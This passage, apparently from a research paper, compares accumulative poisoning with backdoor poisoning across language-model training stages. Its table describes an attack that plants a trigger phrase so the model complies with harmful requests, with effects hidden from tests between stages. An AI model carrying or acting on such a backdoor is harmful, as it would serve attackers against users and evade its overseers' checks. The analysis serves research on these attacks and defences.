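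This attack shares an important feature with accumulative poisoning. Training at one stage leaves the model in a state that changes the effect of later data, and a test between the stages may show nothing unusual. There are also major differences:

| | Accumulative attack | Poisoning across language-model stages |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Lower general accuracy | Make the model comply with harmful requests that contain a chosen phrase |
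| Access to the model | Reads its parameters before every poisoned update | Chooses the poison without using the model's current state |
| Final training | One update on a batch that may be clean | Many updates on data that includes poison |
| When the damage appears | On ordinary inputs after that update | Only when someone uses the phrase |

The language-model attack is easier to carry out because it requires much less knowledge and less precise timing. But its success doesn't show that an attacker could prepare a language model to collapse suddenly when trained on one clean batch. To test that, researchers would need to measure how training on the same batch affects the model's ordinary abilities, rather than its response to a secret phrase, before and after a poisoned stage.
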